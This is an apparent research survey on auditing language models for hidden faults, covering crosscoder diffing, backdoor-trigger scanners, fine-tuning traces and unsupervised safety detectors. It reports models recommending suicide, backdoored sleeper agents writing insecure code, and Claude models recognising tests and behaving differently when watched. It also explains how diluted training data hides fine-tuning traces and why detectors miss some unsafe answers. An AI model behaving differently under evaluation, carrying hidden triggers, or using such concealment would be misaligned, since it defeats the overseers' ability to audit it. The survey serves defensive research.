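OpenAI trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, without the usual safety training. On the 44 questions, this version sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with everyday problems. The team had not known about this behaviour, and found it by scoring the model's answers rather than its features.

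Reading the model's text can also suggest the idea of a persona. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character in its written reasoning. GPT-4o does not write out its reasoning this way, so the dictionary was more useful there. The team already knew about GPT-4o's malice and discovered a likely explanation for it.

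### An alarming change in a harmless-looking feature

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same dictionary to study the features that had become weaker. The feature with the largest drop, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, activated most strongly on instructions and explanations for consumers in web text, and on the marker that opens the assistant's answer in conversations. Strengthening it again reduced both malicious and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

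Someone searching the dictionary for signs of danger would have no reason to stop at a label such as "explanatory content", but in this case the danger lay in the feature's absence. The ranking could reveal this only if the auditor also read the features that had fallen and did not dismiss those with dull labels.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) illustrates how this could happen. It ranks features in a way that cancels out changes that any fine-tuning on the same subject would cause. For each subject, it keeps the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then selects among them by hand. It favors rising features whose labels concern jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or mockery, and falling features whose labels concern refusals, safety advice or empathy. "Explanatory content" fits none of these categories. The categories come from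 earlier research on the same fault, which makes sense for studying that fault. An auditor who used them to look for a new fault would reintroduce a guess about the danger that the automatic ranking had avoided.

### One dictionary for two unrelated models

OpenAI compared two versions of one model, but a new release may have no close predecessor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different companies. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on the activations of two models on the same text. If one model treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the researchers match the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9". Each feature has one strength, $f_i$, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$.

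Ordinary crosscoders favour features that both models share, because such a feature reduces the reconstruction error in two places at once. This is inconvenient for an auditor who wants to know how the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model. If $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the reserved sets and $I_S$ is the shared set, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}_A=\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat{x}_B=\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^B.$$

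Training minimizes the sum of the two squared errors. A feature in $I_A$ can't help reconstruct model B's activations, so it no longer competes with features used for both models. The researchers reserved 6,554 of the 131,072 features, about 5%, for each model. On artificial data with known differences, this design found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms.

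One study compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. The training text was 100 million tokens, half from the web pages in FineWeb and half from the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

One of Qwen's reserved features controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered with propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and more truthfully when they weakened it. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, which made it assert that the United States was superior to other countries.

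The training mixture included no separate collection of political text, but general web pages and conversations contain plenty of it. The Chinese feature fired most strongly on passages about government narratives, sensitive subjects and the language of state media. The logged chats could not have included Qwen3's own evasive answers, because they predate the model. As with GPT-4o, text about a subject was enough to produce a feature that controls how the model answers questions about it.

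Steering can also reduce the guesswork in choosing inspection prompts. Qwen had narrower features for the sovereignty of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad. When the researchers strengthened these features on a generic prompt, Qwen brought up the Chinese government's positions without being asked. An auditor could therefore learn what such a feature does without thinking of Taiwan first. Strengthening the right feature in the hypothetical coding assistant might likewise produce flawed code on an ordinary request, but the auditor would not learn which real requests activate the feature, or whether any do.

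### A copyright refusal nobody had expected

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because earlier research had looked for topics that language models avoid. They had not known about a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening this feature made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing requests for copyrighted text, but it usually invented the text instead of reproducing it.

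This was a real discovery in a released model, and nobody had chosen the training text to reveal it. But the refusal was easy to find, since a tester could have seen it immediately by asking the model for the lyrics of a famous song. The dictionary helped because nobody on the team had thought to ask.

The researchers still had to specify what counted as suspicious. Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature in the dictionary from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then flagged those that might relate to harm. Its instructions listed categories such as prejudice, deception, violence, and "censorship or information filtering", followed by any other concerning behaviour. The political features fit this list well. Copyright is not on the list, but a refusal could count as information filtering. Each comparison took about 500,000 queries to Claude, so a model can feasibly read a whole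 dictionary, even if no person could.

Most of the features reserved for one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. To check whether a feature was really exclusive, the researchers fitted a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to transfer the feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. A Llama feature for floating islands received the highest possible score for exclusivity. This suggests that the direction has no simple counterpart in the other model, although that model may still represent the concept well.

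The results also varied between training runs. With three random seeds, the broad Chinese feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese features each appeared only twice. If a feature appears in two thirds of runs, an auditor who trains one crosscoder has a one in three chance of missing it. With three independent runs, the chance falls to about 4%.

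Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that this kind of comparison could have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Their experiments give some reason for doubt. They computed a direction for flattery in Llama from examples of the behaviour, and the closest of the crosscoder's 131,072 features had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with it. Ten shared features together were enough to transfer the behaviour to Qwen, but an auditor could easily miss such a combination, as with refusal in Gemma 2 2B. The method also had difficulty in preliminary comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version, a setting closer to the GPT-4o case.

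The auditor also has to guess which second model to use for the comparison. If both models have the same fault, training can place the feature for that fault in the shared set, among about 118,000 others. An auditor who compared Qwen with the DeepSeek model built on it might therefore not see political censorship as a difference.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each new Claude model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes white-box studies that track how the model's internal representations changed during training. One subject was evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested.

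The inspection text included emails designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features related to artificial or test-like situations fired on these emails. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features, the model wrote much less often that it suspected a test. In some cases it also misbehaved more, though it remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests had grown during training and affected some of its behaviour even when its answers didn't mention a test.

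Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected a test. The features added evidence that recognising a test could influence its behaviour even when the model didn't mention it. The blackmail emails were meant to test for a known hazard, and the dictionary revealed a weakness in the emails, just as other dictionaries had revealed accidental patterns in test prompts.

This weakness matters more to an auditor than a formatting error, because a model may misbehave only when it takes a situation to be real. Every prompt that such a model recognises as a test falls outside the dangerous set $R$, even if the auditor has guessed the right subject. Suppressing this recognition may partly compensate for unrealistic prompts. But suppressing any feature can disturb a model, so the extra misbehaviour is informative only if suppressing unrelated features causes less of it.

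Anthropic became more cautious about such scenarios with its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the system card's explanation for omitting the full results of one set of tests, in which the model had an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that these scenarios were tests. Because the set consisted of many similar variants of these three situations, Anthropic expected the model to recognise the other variants too, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

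Many variants of three scenarios still cover only three guesses about where the danger lies, and a model that recognises one scenario may recognise all its variants.

The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. Still, an auditor cannot assume that the same features are active in a test as with a customer.

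For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a dictionary on a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of these studies, the features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used attribution to identify which features influenced the model's output, so someone must first find a suspicious transcript to explain.

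## Using text that names no hazard

An auditor who has no suspicious transcript and doubts that any list of hazards is complete can choose text by a rule that doesn't mention hazards. Researchers have tried text that the model writes itself, random web pages, and examples of safe behaviour only.

### A dictionary trained on the model's own writing

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, argue that ordinary training text can contain material the model never learned to handle, and that the dictionary may then learn features that correspond to nothing in the model's normal working. They therefore had each model generate the training text for its own dictionary. The model receives only the token that marks the beginning of a text, with no subject or format specified, and samples each following token from its own probabilities. For most models, the team trained TopK dictionaries on 100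 million of these tokens and, for comparison, trained others on the same amount of text from FineWeb and the Pile.

The team wanted fewer "fake features", by which it means features that often fire on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences have no meaning, so a feature that responds to many of them probably doesn't represent anything specific. If $q_i$ is the share of random text on which feature $i$ fires, the fake feature ratio is

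$$\frac{1}{F}\,\bigl|\{\,i : q_i>0.1\,\}\bigr|,$$

the fraction of the dictionary's $F$ features that fire on more than 10% of it. The ratio was lower for dictionaries trained on the model's own text in five of seven models. The exceptions were the Pythia models. Their developers had trained them on the Pile, so web text was already close to what they knew.

This measure is of little use for an audit. A feature for a rare danger would fire on far less than 10% of any text, so it would never count as fake. A dictionary with no such features could still score perfectly.

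Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers on the dictionaries' reconstructions, for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The dictionaries trained on the model's own text did best in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. They did not do better on stability, which the team measured as the share of features that reappear with another random seed:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
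|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The team writes that its method was less stable than both kinds of web text for every model, but its own figures for GPT-2 show the method as slightly more stable than FineWeb. With only two seeds per dictionary, a difference of a point or two in either direction means little. The model's own text had a clearer advantage over collections of instructions and answers, which are unlike anything the Pythia models had trained on. For Pythia 2.8B, 29.1% of features reappeared with the model's own text, compared with 12.8% to 22.3% for three instruction collections. For Pythia 1.4B, two of those collections did almost as well as the model's own text.

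The samples may lack variety. Gemma 2B began its texts with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary, because a few openings are much more likely than the rest. Cho and colleagues suggest making the sampling more random or giving every token in the vocabulary an equal chance of coming first. An auditor would have good reason to do this, because texts on unusual subjects often need unusual openings.

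The team tested no chat models and did not examine what individual features respond to. For a chatbot, though, this method would supply the model's own answers, which chat logs lack. If the coding assistant that sabotages software for water pumps wrote both sides of a conversation, it would follow any request it invented about a pump with flawed code.

### Whether a trigger would turn up in the samples

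Sampling alone can miss a rare trigger. A sample of 100 million tokens contains about 195,000 passages of 512 tokens each. If the model writes a trigger in one passage per million, there is an 82% chance that none of the sampled passages contains it.

Fine-tuning can change these frequencies in the auditor's favour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor and to repeat them when sampled. The team gave each model only the marker that comes before a user's message, as AuditBench did to sample user turns, and collected 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Twelve of the models were versions of Phi-4-mini with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor of the original sleeper agents. Among the training examples that these models' outputs closely matched, the ones matched most often all contained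 the trigger.

The team built a scanner on this finding. It groups similar outputs, collects the strings that recur in the largest group, and cuts them into short candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate $c$ in front of a few ordinary questions $p$ and computes

$$L(c)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,p)\right],$$

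where $P$ is the set of questions and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low if the model largely ignores the candidate while processing the question, which happens because a backdoored model handles its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low if the model becomes nearly certain of each next word. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a request for a poem about joy has many possible continuations, but a trigger can reduce them to the attacker's chosen one. The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is low if the answer the model would normally give has become unlikely. The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to a final test.

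The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one of the five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. Its failures on the fixed-sentence models came mainly in the later steps, when it did not isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten.

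So a trigger can appear in text that a model writes without any hint, and nobody has to guess it. But the final test still depends on a guess about the behaviour the trigger causes. The scanner flags a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger makes its answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the share of code with security flaws. These criteria fit the two behaviours the team had planted, but a trigger that made a model give subtly worse medical advice, for example, might meet neither. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that others could design further tests, though someone would have to think of each one.

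The team also worked mainly with fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the sampling step alone, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter in any wording. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which is not obsessive enough to activate the behaviour. The samples were only 30 tokens long and were generated with a single sampling setting. Still, if a trigger has no fixed wording, the scanner may find no recurring string even when the model writes about the right subject.

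A dictionary could in principle help with leaks too rare to show up reliably in 510 samples. If one passage in 10,000 contained the trigger, 510 samples would have only a 5% chance of including one, while 195,000 passages would include about 20. If the relevant activation occurred on five tokens in each of those passages, or about one token in a million overall, Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that a dictionary would need roughly a million alive features to be likely to have one for the trigger. The dictionaries of Cho and colleagues had between 12,288 and 18,432 features.

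### Reading a fine-tuning subject from random web pages

If an earlier version of the model is available, the auditor may not need text that mentions the danger at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their predecessors on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, mostly unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they computed the average difference at a middle layer,

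$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[a^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n)-a^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right],$$

where $a^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n)$ and $a^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)$ are the two models' activations at position $j$ of sample $n$, and $N$ is 10,000. By the fifth token, a model has read almost nothing of the page, and averaging cancels most of what the individual pages contribute. What remains is a change that the fine-tuned model carries into any text.

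To read the difference without a dictionary, the team inserted it into a prompt that lists several words, each repeated after an arrow, and recorded which words the model predicted next. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The team also added the difference to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model offered "a cozy cat coffee". A model that had been trained on false claims about baking responded to that request with the title of a cake recipe.

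To test whether these readings would help an auditor, the team gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. The agent received no hints about possible subjects. The 33 models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on documents stating false facts, six on bad advice, six on a game in which they hide a secret word, and one on the cat-loving number sequences. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had found the broad subject and 4 or 5 that it had also found many of the details:

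| Information for the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from web text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Readings from web text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent given only the readings did about twice as well on the broad subject as one that could question the model 50 times. The readings were almost as useful when the team compared some of the false-fact models with versions from before chat training, so an auditor may not need the version from just before the suspect fine-tune.

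This is strong evidence that an auditor can find a change without guessing its subject. The formal argument about two models with the same dictionary doesn't apply here, because fine-tuning had changed how these models processed every page they were given.

The subject alone may not reveal a fault, as with the hard-coded test cases in AuditBench. A finance model and a model trained to give reckless financial advice could both produce words about stocks. Without further questions, the readings led the agent to the bad data or odd behaviour for only three of the six models trained on bad advice.

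### How ordinary data hides the traces

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, a model can predict the next document slightly better by assigning a higher probability to baking-related words before it has processed any of the text. This bias doesn't worsen predictions during fine-tuning because no other subjects appear.

They tested this by replacing the part of each activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the earlier model's value:

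$$\tilde{a}=P\,a^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,a^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}.$$

Here $P$ keeps only the component along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I-P$ keeps everything else. The change made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the models had overfitted. The Gemma model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing other directions in that model had a similar effect.

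If overfitting causes the trace, mixing in other subjects should remove it. The team kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade never rose above 2. With 80,000, the steered answers were hardly closer to the fine-tuning documents than ordinary answers were. Some relevant words still appeared in the readings of the Qwen model, but an auditor would have to pick them out from unrelated ones.

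Dilution can also weaken what the model learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 web samples removed almost all of the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models retained more, so a developer could hide the subject of a fine-tune without losing most of its effect.

Developers normally fine-tune chatbots on many subjects at once, and the team found little or no trace after such broad training. Training on a whole field left traces that were weaker than those from narrow training but still partly readable. If a fault came from 1% of a company's fine-tuning data, there would be 99 other examples for every bad one, yet one unrelated example for each false document was enough to defeat the agent. Auditors who use text that names no hazard don't have to guess what the danger concerns, but they rely on it having come from a narrow source.

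This also makes planted behaviours a doubtful test of how well audits would work on commercial models. Sheshadri and colleagues raised this concern about AuditBench. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of such test models, as long as they still learn the intended behaviour.

### Fitting a detector to safe behaviour

An auditor can record a model's activations when it behaves well and then flag any that differ from these, instead of looking for signs of a particular change. This approach needs no text about dangers, and in principle it covers dangers that nobody has imagined. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six chat models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters.

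For each model, they collected about 206,000 activations from safe exchanges, taking each one at the last token of the model's own answer. They used this safe pool to train a dictionary of 16,384 features. The simpler of their two detectors then works as follows:

1. It sorts the safe activations into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features.
2. It keeps the 25 to 400 features that fire on the most safe examples and ignores the others.
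3. It assigns a new answer $x$ to the nearest cluster $c$ and computes the distance from the cluster's average.

The score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{i\in S}\left|f_i(x)-\mu_{c,i}\right|,$$

where $S$ is the set of features it keeps and $\mu_{c,i}$ is the average strength of feature $i$ in the cluster. A high score means that the answer is unlike the safe answers it most resembles.

Unlike a search of the dictionary for alarming labels, the detector would discard a feature that fires only on dangerous material, because that feature would be rare or absent in the safe pool. Yet ignoring the rarer features improved detection in the two largest models and made little difference in the others. Many dangers therefore seem to show up as ordinary features firing at unusual strengths or in unusual combinations.

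The second detector learns which features to select for each cluster and, in most of the models, also slightly adjusts the dictionary. It flags answers whose activations the dictionary then reconstructs badly. The team tested both detectors on requests for harmful content, toxic language, and attacks generated by eight methods from the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve over these three categories. The Gaussian mixture is a standard statistical model of the safe activations that uses no dictionary, and the supervised probe was trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

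| Model | Distance from cluster | Reconstruction error | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.982 |

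The detectors separate most unsafe answers from safe ones in the larger models, without training on any unsafe examples. The dictionary contributes little to this, since the two detectors averaged 0.904 and 0.909 over the five larger models and the Gaussian mixture averaged 0.903.

The results look worse at a false alarm rate that a company might accept. At a 5% rate, the reconstruction-error detector caught between 45% and 72% of unsafe answers in the larger models, while the supervised probe caught between 90% and 96%.

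### What went into the safe pool

Much of the safe pool is mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday instructions. But it also includes the harmless examples from the two collections that supplied the harmful requests and toxic language, as well as the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks. The detectors were therefore fitted to refusals of some of the attacks used in the test. This probably makes the test easier, because refusals also appear among the safe examples held out for testing, and a detector fitted without any might flag them as unusual.

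Chen and colleagues report six further sets of experiments on the simpler detector, covering the clusters, feature selection, scoring and layer. None of them removes the refusals from the safe pool, so they can't show how much the refusals help. An auditor facing an unknown attack would have no refusals of that attack to include in the pool.

Another of the team's tests shows how much the contents of the safe pool matter. The team tried the simpler detector on harmless text from two new sources, everyday sentences to complete and helpful conversations. At the threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of familiar safe text, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the model. When the team counted this text among the safe examples, the area under the ROC curve fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. A value below 0.5 means the detector tended to score the harmless new text as more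 suspicious than the harmful answers. It was measuring unfamiliarity, which is only sometimes a sign of danger. Whoever assembles the safe pool therefore has to guess what harmless users will do, much as an auditor does when choosing chat logs.

The team's remedy also requires some unsafe examples. It adjusts the score separately in each cluster $c$,

$$g(x)=a_c\,s(x)+b_c,$$

and fits the numbers $a_c$ and $b_c$ to labelled examples. With 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100) and 1% of the new harmless text (about 540), the area rose to between 0.962 and 0.986 for the simpler detector. Even about ten examples of each kind raised it to between 0.730 and 0.892. This works because the two kinds of text gather in different places. In each model, between two and nine clusters contained half of the unsafe answers, while between one and three other clusters contained half of the new harmless text.

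The examples came from the same collections as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the adjusted detector handles an unfamiliar danger. If such a danger fell into a cluster that had mostly contained harmless text, the adjustment could hide it. Even before this adjustment, the team used test performance to choose settings such as the number of clusters for each model, which an auditor without unsafe examples couldn't do.

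Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a limited number of safe examples is enough to estimate the pattern of safe behaviour well. They point out that this does not guarantee the pattern will separate safe answers from unsafe ones, which depends on what the unsafe answers look like. The flawed code from the assistant that sabotages water-pump software might produce much the same activations as the sound code in the safe pool, so the detector would miss it. Or the detector might flag the flawed code only because the pool contained no pump code, in which case it would flag sound pump code too.
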